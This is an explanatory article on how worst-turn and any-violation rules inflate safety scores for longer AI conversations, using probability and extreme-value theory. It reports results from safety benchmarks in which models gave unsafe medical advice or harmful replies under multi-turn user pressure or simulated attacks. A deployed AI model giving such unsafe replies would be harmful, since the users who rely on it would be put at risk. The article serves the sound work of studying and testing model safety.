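# Length bias in conversation scores that take the worst turn or flag any violation

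## What the worst-turn and any-violation rules do

Evaluations of conversational AI models often work in two steps. A judge, usually another AI model, scores each turn, which is one user message and the model's reply. A rule then combines the turn scores into one result for the whole conversation. Two common rules are the maximum-score rule, which gives the conversation the worst score among its turns, and the any-violation rule, which flags the conversation if the judge flagged at least one turn.

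Both rules tend to give higher results for longer conversations, even when the model behaves no worse on any turn. Evaluators use these results to compare models and groups of users whose conversations differ in length, so part of any apparent difference in behaviour may be due to the number of turns.

### From turn scores to a verdict

Suppose a user with a bad cold talks to a chatbot for six turns. A judge rates the medical risk of each reply from 0 (none) to 10 (grave), and the evaluator flags any turn that scores at or above a threshold of 5. On the fourth turn, the chatbot recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller.

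| Turn | Score | Flag | Highest score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | no | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | no | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | yes | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | no | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | no | 7 |

The maximum-score rule gives this conversation a 7, and the any-violation rule gives it a flag. Both results come from turn 4 alone, so neither would change if the chatbot withdrew its advice on turn 5 and sent the user to a pharmacist.

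The evaluator chooses the threshold. A threshold of 3 would also flag turn 6, which would double the number of flagged turns but not change the verdict on the conversation. At a threshold of 8, the conversation would pass.

A violation is a turn in which the model actually shows the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. A flag is the judge's verdict that a turn is a violation, and the judge can be wrong. Turn 4 in the example is a violation by assumption. In real data, the evaluator sees flags and can learn which turns are violations only by checking the turns.

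A judge can also score a conversation by reading the whole transcript and giving one rating. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an audit of chatbots in mental health conversations, compared such ratings with scores a judge gave separately to each chatbot reply, paired with the user message before it. The average turn score closely tracked the full-conversation rating, so a judge that reads a whole transcript may behave more like an average than a maximum.

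### One rule in two forms

Write s₁, …, sₙ for the scores of the n turns and c for the threshold. Then

max(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ c exactly when sᵢ ≥ c for at least one turn i.

The maximum is the score of one of the turns, and no turn scores higher, so it reaches the threshold exactly when at least one turn does. The any-violation rule is therefore the maximum-score rule with a cut-off applied at the end.

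The link also holds for averages over many conversations. The conversation rate is the share of conversations that the any-violation rule flags. When scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the average maximum score equals the sum of the conversation rates at thresholds 1 through 10. For example, a conversation with a maximum of 7 is flagged at each threshold from 1 to 7, so it adds 7 to the total number of flags. If longer conversations have a higher conversation rate at every threshold, they must also have a higher average maximum.

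On many safety and quality scales, lower scores are worse, so the worst score is the minimum. The minimum is at or below the threshold exactly when at least one turn's score is. Reversing the scale gives the earlier case, where the worst score is the maximum. For example, on a scale from 1 to 7, replacing each score s with 8 − s turns a minimum of 3 or less into a maximum of 5 or more.

Published evaluations use all of these forms. The judge's instructions in *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a benchmark for spoken dialogues, base a severity rating from 0 to 5 on the most severe unsafe content in any turn. *AnthroDial* (2026), a benchmark of human-like dialogue, applies the any-violation rule in a strict check, which a case passes only if it is valid and meets every criterion in all its turns and in an overall assessment. *MT-Bench-101* (2024), a benchmark of 1,388 dialogues with about three turns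 each, has GPT-4 score every reply from 1 to 10 and gives the dialogue the lowest of these scores. One stated reason is that the benchmark supplies good earlier replies as context, and a model could otherwise inflate its score by copying their pattern.

The usual argument for taking the minimum turn score is that one serious error spoils a conversation. *Soda-Eval* (2024), a study of automatic dialogue evaluation, used the minimum instead of the average for this reason, but most dialogues then received the same score of 2. A worst-turn score can therefore make conversations much harder to tell apart.

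In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) rated real health conversations by their least safe reply. They identified 15,555 such conversations in chat histories donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge scored the health-related replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). A conversation was high-risk if its lowest score was 3 or below, a cut-off the researchers describe as their own convention. By this measure, 20.6% of the conversations in Nigeria and 26.3% of those in Pakistan were high-risk, with India and Brazil in between.

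The researchers then applied the rule again, giving each user the score of their lowest-scoring conversation. Between 51.6% and 61.7% of users, depending on the country, were classed as high-risk. The replies and their scores had not changed. The only difference was that each score now covered all of a user's health conversations instead of one. The median number of these conversations per user ranged from four to seven across the four countries.

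### Three questions for one number

A reader who sees that a model "failed in 30% of conversations" may want to know how often the model misbehaves, how many conversations contain misbehaviour, or how bad the worst moments are. Each question needs a different measure. In the invented conversation, the share of flagged turns, or per-turn rate, is one in six, the conversation contains a flag, and its worst score is 7.

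*TAF-MED* (2026), a medical benchmark, ran 4,000 three-turn conversations in which a user says they intend to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% on the first turn, 63.0% on the second and 53.1% on the third. At least one unsafe reply appeared in 71.6% of conversations, so the conversation rate was higher than the rate on any single turn. Some models recovered on the third turn, but the any-violation rule still flags a conversation if an earlier reply was unsafe.

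In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) tested 20 models on 600 scripted five-turn dialogues in which a patient pushes the model increasingly hard to endorse an unsafe belief. They used four different prompts for each dialogue, which gave 48,000 conversations.

| Data | Turns per conversation | Per-turn rate | Conversation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TAF-MED*, all models | 3 | 47.5% | 71.6% |
| Joy and Farhan, all models | 5 | 50.5% | 86.8% |
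| Joy and Farhan, Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 34.7% | 63.5% |
| Joy and Farhan, GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | 34.9% | 78.3% |

In the last two rows, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe answers almost equally often, but their conversation rates differ by about 15 percentage points. Every conversation had five turns, so length can't explain the difference. Llama's unsafe answers were concentrated in fewer conversations, averaging about 2.7 per conversation that had any, compared with 2.2 for GPT-OSS. The conversation rate correctly shows that more GPT-OSS conversations contain an unsafe answer, but it would mislead an evaluator who used it to compare how often the two models give unsafe answers.

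Neither rate measures severity. At a threshold of 5, a conversation with a worst score of 5 and one with a worst score of 10 count the same. The individual scores do show the difference. In the ChatGPT health data, between 9.8% and 13.6% of conversations had a lowest score of 2, which the rubric calls "unsafe", and 4.4% to 6.0% had a lowest score of 1, which it calls "highly dangerous".

Some measures deliberately combine how severe the worst message is with how many messages are suspicious. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), a method for detecting attacks that a user spreads over several messages, starts from the highest score of any user or tool message and adds a weighted term for the share of those messages that scored above zero. It does not score the model's replies. The combined score may suit an alarm, but a reader cannot tell from it whether one message was very suspicious or many were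 slightly suspicious.

When the question is how often a model misbehaves per turn, length bias is the part of a difference in conversation scores that comes from the number of turns rather than from behaviour on each turn. Suppose the user in the invented conversation had closed the chat window after turn 3 and opened a new one, and the chatbot had replied exactly as before. The record would then hold two conversations of three turns each, with worst scores of 2 and 7. The conversation rate would drop from 100% to 50% and the average worst score from 7 to 4.5, but the per-turn rate would still be one in six.

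Length here means the number of scored turns. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella excluded messages that a classifier had marked as unrelated to health, so they counted a long chat with one medical question as a short conversation.

Researchers also use "length bias" to mean a judge's preference for longer answers, which is a separate problem about the length of a single answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses the term this way. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that the longer of two summaries won about 74% of decided comparisons.

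### Real violations and false flags

Two things accumulate as a conversation gets longer, and one is real violations. If a model gives dangerous advice on a small share of turns, a user who stays for thirty turns will on average receive more of it than a user who leaves after three, so the longer conversation is more likely to contain a violation. Whether an evaluator should remove that effect depends on the question, and for some questions the unadjusted conversation rate is the right answer.

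False flags accumulate in the same way. In a long, harmless conversation about a crime novel, the judge has a small chance on each turn of mistaking a character's threat for a threat by the model, and one such mistake flags the whole conversation. This effect is unwanted because it reflects the judge's errors and the length of the conversation rather than the model's behavior.

The any-violation rule also treats the judge's false flags and missed violations unequally. A single false flag turns a clean conversation into a flagged one, while a missed violation changes the verdict only if the judge flags no other turn. False flags therefore do more damage in longer conversations, and misses tend to do less. The two kinds of error partly cancel in a per-turn rate.

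A judge's accuracy on single turns is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on conversations. Joy and Farhan compared their AI judge with two human annotators on 500 turns and found a mean agreement of 92.5%, which is high for this kind of work. But with disagreement on 7.5% of turns, many conversations could still contain at least one disputed turn, and the agreement figure does not show how many of the disputed verdicts were false flags.

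A more direct test is to check the flagged conversations themselves. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined 128 conversations with a high-risk score, and one author could trace every conversation to a concrete failure, such as a drug dosage without a warning. This is some evidence that false flags were rare in their data, but it is weaker than a blind check would be, because the author was looking for failures in conversations already labeled high-risk.

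### The warning in a study of ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used the any-violation rule and pointed out this problem themselves in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a large joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab of how often people use the chatbot for emotional purposes. They built 25 classifiers, each of which prompts an AI model to look for one kind of emotional cue. Five read a whole conversation for broad themes such as loneliness. The other twenty look for specific cues, such as whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name or whether the user is seeking emotional support. Twelve of these read single user messages, six read single chatbot messages and two read an exchange of both.

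The researchers ran each specific classifier only on conversations in which a related broad classifier had found something. If the specific classifier activated on any message or exchange, they marked it as activated for the whole conversation. This is the any-violation rule, with an activation counting as a flag. "Violation" is a neutral term here, since a user who looks for comfort is doing nothing wrong. The scored unit is often a single message instead of a full turn, but the rule works the same way.

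In a footnote to this procedure, Phang and colleagues warn that it can introduce "a bias toward false positives for long conversations". They explain in their appendix that the longer a conversation is, the more likely it is that at least one message triggers the classifier by mistake. The initial screening by the broad classifiers should keep out many unemotional conversations, but it doesn't prevent mistaken flags within a long conversation that passes. The warning covers only false flags. Genuine cues also accumulate with length, so even a perfect classifier would flag long conversations more often.

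The warning about the any-message rule matters most for the study's randomised trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT over 28 days and produced 31,857 conversations. For more than three million conversations from the ChatGPT platform, the researchers instead used a variant that evaluated each conversation in a single query. In the trial, participants who used the chatbot more activated the classifiers more often. They also tended to have longer conversations, so length could explain some of this, although the pattern looked broadly similar after a length adjustment in the appendix. The published results use the unadjusted scores, which the researchers considered simpler to interpret.

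In a companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed the same trial with the same classifiers but calculated activation rates over individual messages. Both papers mention the difference in a footnote. A reader who compares the two papers' figures for pet names would be comparing a share of messages with a share of conversations.

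## Why the chance of a flag grows with the number of turns

A longer conversation is more likely to be flagged because each extra turn gives the judge another chance to flag it, and no later turn can remove a flag.

### The formula for independent turns

Suppose the judge flags every turn with the same probability p, and a flag on one turn doesn't change the chance of a flag on any other. Each turn then escapes a flag with probability 1 − p. A conversation of n turns passes only if all n turns escape, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

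conversation rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Per-turn rate p | 1 turn | 5 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |

At first the rate grows almost linearly and is close to np. With p at 1%, the rate over five turns is 4.9%, while np is 5%. The product np is slightly too high because it counts a conversation once for every flag. It overstates the rate by about 5% when np is 0.1 and by about 10% when np is 0.2.

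When the per-turn rate p is small, the conversation rate depends almost entirely on p times the number of turns. A per-turn rate of 0.1% over 200 turns gives a conversation rate of 18.1%, and a per-turn rate of 1% over 20 turns gives 18.2%. An evaluator who sees only the conversation rate can't tell whether a model misbehaves ten times as often per turn or has conversations ten times as long.

The conversation rate reaches 50% when (1 − p)ⁿ equals one half, at about 0.69/p turns (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). That is about 690 turns when p is 0.1%, 69 when it is 1% and 14 when it is 5%. The half-life of a radioactive substance is calculated in the same way. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this calculation to AI agents doing long tasks. A constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human fitted the agents' results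 well, so each agent had its own half-life.

Once more than half of conversations have a flag, the curve flattens, because a second flag doesn't change a conversation's score. Differences in behaviour then become harder to see. If one model is flagged on 5% of turns and another on 1%, the first model's share of flagged conversations is five times the second's when conversations last one turn, but only about 1.2 times when they last 200 turns.

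The formula also assumes that every turn carries the same risk. If a user spends fifteen of twenty turns on greetings and small talk, a better value for n may be five. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a study of agents that overlook safety constraints, counts safety-critical opportunities instead of dialogue turns in its own probability bound.

### When the risk changes from turn to turn

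Users often press harder as a conversation goes on, and a model may become more or less careful. The hazard at turn t, written hₜ, is the probability that the first flag comes at that turn, given that none came before. A conversation passes if it survives the first turn, then the second, and so on, which gives

conversation rate = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

This version is exact even when turns depend on one another, because each hazard accounts for the earlier turns. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to resist multi-turn attacks, derives a lower limit from it. If the hazard never drops below some value m above zero, the conversation rate is at least 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, so it must approach 100% as the number of turns grows. Without such a minimum, the conversation rate may level off well below 100%. For example, if the hazard starts at 10% and halves on every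 turn, the conversation rate never passes 19%.

Li and colleagues also use an upper limit called the union bound. Let pₜ be the share of all conversations with a flag at turn t, whether or not an earlier turn had one. Then

conversation rate ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The bound doesn't assume independence, because the right-hand side counts a conversation once for each flag and the left-hand side counts it at most once. If the judge flags 1% of turns at every position in 20-turn conversations, the share of conversations with a flag must be between 1%, the rate on any single turn, and 20%. If turns are independent, the share is 18.2%, so dependence between turns can raise it by at most 1.8 percentage points but can lower it by up to 17.2.

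The product formula also shows why a rising conversation rate is no evidence of a rising hazard. Each extra turn multiplies the chance of passing by at most 1, so the conversation rate cannot fall. If the hazard is 5% on the first turn and drops to 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% over the next four turns, the conversation rate still climbs from 5.0% to 8.8%, 11.5%, 13.3% and 14.2%. To find out whether the hazard is rising, an evaluator has to compare the growth with what a constant hazard would produce.

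Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide data for such a comparison in *CompanionSafe*. They tested ten models in the role of an AI companion, while another model played a user trying to draw out a particular harmful behaviour. They ran each of 1,300 settings separately at one, three, five and seven turns. Their judge read the whole dialogue and called it unsafe if any reply was unsafe, even if a later reply was safe. The last two columns below are calculated from their averages.

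| Turns | Unsafe dialogues | Expected at a constant 9.8% per turn | Implied hazard per added turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 26.6% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 40.3% | 3.4% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 51.4% | 2.1% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that safety risks increase as interactions become longer. That is true of the risk per conversation, but the implied risk per turn falls. Nine of the ten models stayed below their own constant-rate prediction at every length. The exception, MiniMax-M3, went from 2.6% at one turn to 10.3% at three, where a constant rate would give 7.7%, so its risk per turn may have risen early on.

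How much the hazard falls is uncertain. Among the unsafe seven-turn dialogues, 16.4% first became unsafe at turn 1. That is about 4.6% of all seven-turn dialogues, less than half the 9.8% in the one-turn runs. Using the seven-turn dialogues alone, the hazard is about 4.6% at turn 1, 6.1% per turn at turns 2–3, 4.7% at turns 4–5 and 3.0% at turns 6–7. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the judge had to quote only one unsafe reply and may sometimes have quoted a later, clearer one. In both calculations, the hazard is lower at the end than at turns 2–3.

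A real fall in the average hazard doesn't necessarily mean that models become safer during a conversation. The riskiest settings tend to produce flags early and drop out of the unflagged group, leaving the safer ones. The same problem arises with AI agents. Ord later gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a curve drawn across many tasks can't separate a change in hazard within a task from differences between tasks.

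### False flags in clean conversations

The formula applies to a judge's mistakes as well as to real violations. A judge's specificity is the share of clean turns that it leaves unflagged. At 99% specificity, each clean turn has a 1% chance of a false flag. If these errors are independent, the judge flags 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of clean 20-turn conversations, and about 40% of clean 50-turn ones.

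When violations are rare, most flagged conversations can be false positives. Suppose a model commits a violation on 0.1% of turns, and a judge catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of clean turns. Over 20 independent turns, about 2% of conversations contain a violation, but the judge flags almost 20% of conversations.

A specificity of 99% is realistic for a good classifier on familiar data, but it may not carry over to other data. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tested a filter from the health company Verily that looks for signs of a mental health crisis in single messages. Its specificity was 99.2% on Verily's own dataset and 85.9% on one from NVIDIA. Over 20 independent clean messages, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 15% at the first specificity and 95% at the second.

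Real errors may not be independent, however. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that detects when a user may harm themselves or others, and compared its verdicts with those of psychologists. Specificity was 96% for turns and 85% for whole conversations. The transcripts averaged about 14 turns, so if errors were independent, the system would have flagged about 44% of clean conversations instead of 15%. The false flags must have clustered, and some may have fallen on safe turns in conversations that did contain risk, where they would not lower the specificity for whole conversations.

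The union bound guarantees that fewer than 1% of clean 20-turn conversations will be falsely flagged if the per-turn false-flag rate is below 0.05% (a specificity above 99.95%), whether or not the errors cluster in the same conversations. An evaluator would need to check thousands of clean turns to confirm a rate that low.

### A test on conversations of five to seven turns

Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) varied conversation length directly in *SAGE*, a safety testing framework from Microsoft. They paired 900 opening topics with simulated users of different personalities and ran them against seven models, which gave 6,300 conversations. They set the maximum length at five, six or seven turns, with about 2,100 conversations at each limit.

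Their "defect rate" is the share of conversations with at least one harmful turn. The judge, GPT-4o, read each conversation once and gave one verdict, and it was instructed to label the whole conversation harmful if any reply was harmful. The paper reports the turn limits but not the actual number of turns, so the calculation below assumes that every conversation reached its limit.

The defect rate was 5.7% with a limit of five turns, 6.7% with six and 7.9% with seven. A constant per-turn rate of about 1.17% matches the first figure, and the formula then predicts 6.8% for six turns and 7.9% for seven.

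| Models | Defect rate at 5 / 6 / 7 turns | Predicted from the 5-turn rate at 6 / 7 turns | Refusal rate at 5 / 6 / 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 5.7% / 6.7% / 7.9% | 6.8% / 7.9% | 26.0% / 26.6% / 31.1% |
| Llama-2 (two models) | 2.4% / 3.7% / 3.5% | 2.9% / 3.3% | 49.7% / 49.2% / 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.5% / 5.5% / 6.2% | 6.6% / 7.6% | 13.8% / 18.5% / 19.7% |
| Mistral (two models) | 8.2% / 9.4% / 9.5% | 9.8% / 11.3% | 15.4% / 14.6% / 15.5% |
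| Phi-3 (two models) | 6.6% / 7.4% / 11.5% | 7.9% / 9.1% | 19.1% / 20.2% / 24.6% |

The refusal rates in the top row are averages of the family figures, weighted by the number of models. A refusal here means the model declined to engage with the user.

The individual families fit less well. GPT-4o and the Mistral models rose more slowly than predicted, and the Phi-3 models jumped at seven turns. Jindal and colleagues point out that defects stopped rising where refusals rose sharply, as with GPT-4o between five and six turns and Llama-2 between six and seven. Both rates rose in the Phi-3 models, which Jindal and colleagues attribute to the models refusing early in a conversation but not later. These explanations may be right, but chance could also account for all the departures. Each family's rate at each limit rests on about 600 conversations, or 300 for GPT-4o, so the sampling error is about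 one percentage point.

Jindal and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between five and seven turns. They suggest that models may become vulnerable as an attack grows subtler over several turns, or that longer conversations offer "simply more opportunities to exploit". The second explanation is enough to account for the overall figures. It would also account for the "almost linear" decline in safety that they describe, since np is still below 0.1 at seven turns. In the abstract of the published version, they state only that harm increases with conversation length, which a reader could easily take to mean that the models behave worse in later turns.

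The close fit doesn't prove that the hazard was constant, because with only three lengths so close together, many patterns of hazard would fit equally well. The hazard was probably low at first and higher near the end, since the simulated user was instructed to start with harmless messages and press for harmful replies later, and was given the current turn number and the planned total.

The researchers also sent each opening topic to the models as a single message. The defect rate was 3.4%, compared with 6.7% for the full conversations, and they present the doubling as a reason to test over several turns. If each of six turns had been as risky as that single message, the formula would give about 19%, so the risk per turn was apparently lower in the full conversations, even though their overall defect rate was higher.

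### Why the average length is not enough

Real conversations vary much more in length than these did, and putting their mean length into the formula usually gives too high a conversation rate. Turn n + 1 raises the rate by p(1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows, so the curve is concave. The extra turns in a long conversation therefore add less to the rate than the missing turns in a short one take away.

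Suppose two-thirds of conversations have 5 turns and one-third have 50, so that the mean is 20. With a per-turn rate of 5%, the formula gives 22.6% for the short conversations and 92.3% for the long ones. The overall share of conversations flagged is therefore 45.8%, while the formula for 20 turns gives 64.2%. Estimating the per-turn rate from 45.8% and the mean length of 20 would give about 3% instead of 5%.

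The correct calculation applies the formula to each length and averages the results, weighted by the share of conversations at that length. The two methods give nearly the same result while the curve is almost straight. In this example, both give 2.0% at a per-turn rate of 0.1%. At higher rates, two models with the same per-turn rate and mean length can have quite different conversation rates, and the model whose conversations vary more in length will tend to look safer.

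## Why the highest score in a conversation grows with the number of turns

Rating each turn from 1 to 10 gives more detail than only flagging turns, but a conversation's highest (worst) score depends on its length in the same way. How fast that score rises with the number of turns depends on how often single turns get very high scores.

### The distribution of the maximum

Write F(x) for the chance that a single turn scores x or lower. The worst score in a conversation is x or lower only if every turn scores x or lower. If the n turn scores are independent and all follow the same distribution, this happens with probability

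P(maximum ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ.

Suppose 90% of turns score 4 or lower. The highest score is then at most 4 in 90% of one-turn conversations, 59% of five-turn conversations and 12% of twenty-turn conversations. If turns that score 5 or higher are flagged, these are the conversations with no flags, so the earlier formula for flags is the same calculation at a single threshold.

The highest score grows more slowly as the conversation goes on. If ties are impossible, each of the n turns is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that turn n sets a new highest score is 1/n. The second turn does so half the time and the twentieth 5% of the time.

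To find the average worst score, take scores that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected maximum is

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the bell curve and Φ is its version of F. In this formula, one turn scores x, the other n − 1 turns score lower, and any of the n turns can be the highest. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives code for twice this quantity, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n values.

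The expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean, is 0 for one turn, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. If a judge's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the average worst score is 3.0 in one-turn conversations, 4.7 in five-turn conversations and 5.8 in twenty-turn conversations. Going from five turns to twenty raises the average worst score by about 0.7 standard deviations, the same increase as if the model had become 0.7 standard deviations worse on every turn.

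Many texts approximate the expected maximum by √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) shows that this is much too high at ordinary sample sizes. For 50 values the approximation is 2.80 and the exact answer is 2.25. Even for a billion values, it is 6.44 instead of 6.09. An evaluator who used it to correct for length would subtract too much.

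The highest score grows with the number of turns because scores vary from turn to turn. Two models with the same mean score can therefore have very different worst scores. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 3, the average worst score over twenty turns is 4.9 for a model with a standard deviation of 1 and 6.7 for one with a standard deviation of 2.

Random errors by the judge also increase the spread of the scores. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the judge adds independent normal errors with the same standard deviation, the combined standard deviation is 1.41. The expected maximum over twenty turns then rises from 1.87 to 2.64, because the highest-scoring turn tends to be one that the judge rated too harshly.

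### Three kinds of growth

Not all scores follow a bell curve, so the table gives the expected maximum for four distributions. Each distribution has its own units, so only the pattern down each column matters.

| Turns | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Normal, mean 0 | Exponential, mean 1 | Power law, mean 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 2.28 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
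| 20 | 0.95 | 1.87 | 3.60 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 17.7 |

Uniform scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On average, n of them divide that interval into n + 1 equal pieces, so the average highest score is n/(n + 1). Each new highest score covers, on average, half the remaining distance to 1, so little distance soon remains.

For exponential scores, the chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ. A turn that beats the previous worst score beats it by 1 unit on average, however high that score was. Since turn k sets a new worst score with probability 1/k, the expected maximum over n turns is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is close to log n + 0.58. Doubling the length of a long conversation adds about 0.69 to the expected maximum, whether from 20 turns to 40 or from 200 to 400.

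In the power-law column, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for any x above 1. A new worst score is on average twice the one it replaces. The worst score grows roughly with the square root of the number of turns, so a conversation four times as long has a worst score about twice as high.

These patterns are examples of a general result, the extreme-value theorem. It concerns the maximum of n independent scores from one distribution, after subtracting a number aₙ and dividing by a positive number bₙ, both of which may depend on n. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum approaches a limit as n grows, and the limit is not a single point, it must belong to one of three families. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett identified the families in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko gave the conditions for each in 1943. Majumdar, Pal and Schehr derive the growth rates in *Extreme value statistics of correlated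 random variables* (2019).

| Family | Limiting distribution | Scores on single turns | How the worst score rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e⁻ᶻ) | High scores become rare faster than under any power law, as with normal and exponential scores | Slowly: like log n for exponential scores and more slowly still for normal ones |
| Fréchet | exp(−z^(−α)) for z above 0 | The chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−α) | Like n^(1/α) |
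| Weibull | exp(−(−z)^β) for z below 0 | There is an upper limit, and the chance of scoring within a distance d of it falls like d^β | Towards the limit, with a gap that shrinks like n^(−1/β) |

The central limit theorem is the counterpart for averages, which approach a normal distribution for almost any scores with finite variance. The theorem for maxima is weaker because it does not guarantee that a limit exists. Majumdar and colleagues add that convergence to the limit is extremely slow. For conversations of five or fifty turns, F(x)ⁿ works better and doesn't require choosing a limiting family.

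The families also differ in how much the worst score varies between conversations of the same length. As conversations get longer, this variation shrinks for normal scores and stays about the same for exponential scores. For power-law scores, it grows along with the maximum, and a few extreme conversations can dominate a model's average.

The family is hard to identify from data because it depends on the rarest scores. One standard method uses only scores above a high threshold and estimates a shape parameter from how far they exceed it. The parameter is positive for the Fréchet family, zero for Gumbel and negative for Weibull. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes that researchers commit in advance to checks they will run before trusting such an estimate, including whether the fitted curve matches the data and whether the result holds when the threshold changes.

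### A scale that ends at 10

Most judges use a short scale of whole numbers. Suppose a judge scores each turn by two invented models from 1 (harmless) to 10 (worst), and the scores are independent across turns. Model B gets each score from 5 to 10 twice as often as model A.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 25% | 15% | 8% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
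| Model B | 28% | 25% | 15% | 8% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The average maximum is again the sum of the conversation rates at all ten thresholds. The rate at threshold k is 1 − F(k − 1)ⁿ, and F(0) is zero because no turn scores below 1. So

average maximum = 10 − [F(1)ⁿ + F(2)ⁿ + … + F(9)ⁿ].

| Turns | Average maximum, A | Average maximum, B | Difference | Conversations with a 10, A | Conversations with a 10, B |
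|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 7.7% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 33.0% | 55.2% |
| 500 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 86.5% | 98.2% |

At first, extra turns make the two models easier to tell apart. The maximum is sensitive to high scores, where the models differ most, and the gap between their average maximums grows from 0.6 points to 1.1. But by 500 turns, almost every conversation has a worst score of 10, so the models look nearly identical even though one still gets high scores twice as often. Length bias also fades once both models reach the top of the scale, but only because the score then stays near 10 regardless of length or model.

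Few conversations have 500 turns, but with a harsher judge or a worse model, much shorter conversations often reach the highest possible score. If 5% of turns score 10, then 64% of twenty-turn conversations and 92% of fifty-turn conversations do so. The bunched scores in *Soda-Eval* show a similar loss of detail in real data. Length also affects scores well below the maximum. Model A's highest score averages 6.8 over twenty turns, while the worse model B's averages 5.7 over five. One possible remedy is a threshold that rises with length.

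The Weibull family does not apply here, even though the scale has an upper limit, because it requires scores to become ever rarer as they approach the limit, and a fixed share of turns scores exactly 10. As conversations get longer, the worst score becomes 10 with near certainty. F(x)ⁿ still gives the exact distribution of the worst score at every length.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

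Some researchers use the growth of the maximum to predict rare failures. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who will send billions, and the worst of those billions will probably be worse than anything in the test.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of queries to estimate how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This chance can be well above zero even if the model refused when the researchers tried the query once.

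Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score of −log(−log p), which has no upper limit. A probability of 1% becomes −1.5, 50% becomes 0.4 and 99.99% becomes 9.2. They then assume that the highest scores behave as in the Gumbel family, where the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially, so the logarithm of that share falls along a straight line. To forecast the worst of n queries, they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that only one query in n should exceed.

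The main experiment used 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. It measured how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

On average, the forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Jones and colleagues call their forecasts high-quality, and 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Since the average miss was much larger than that, some of the others must have been very far off.

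Most of the evidence that the Gumbel family is the right one comes from this performance. The researchers also offer an analogy with how a model's prediction errors shrink as its training grows, but they present it as intuition, not proof. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest in the test.

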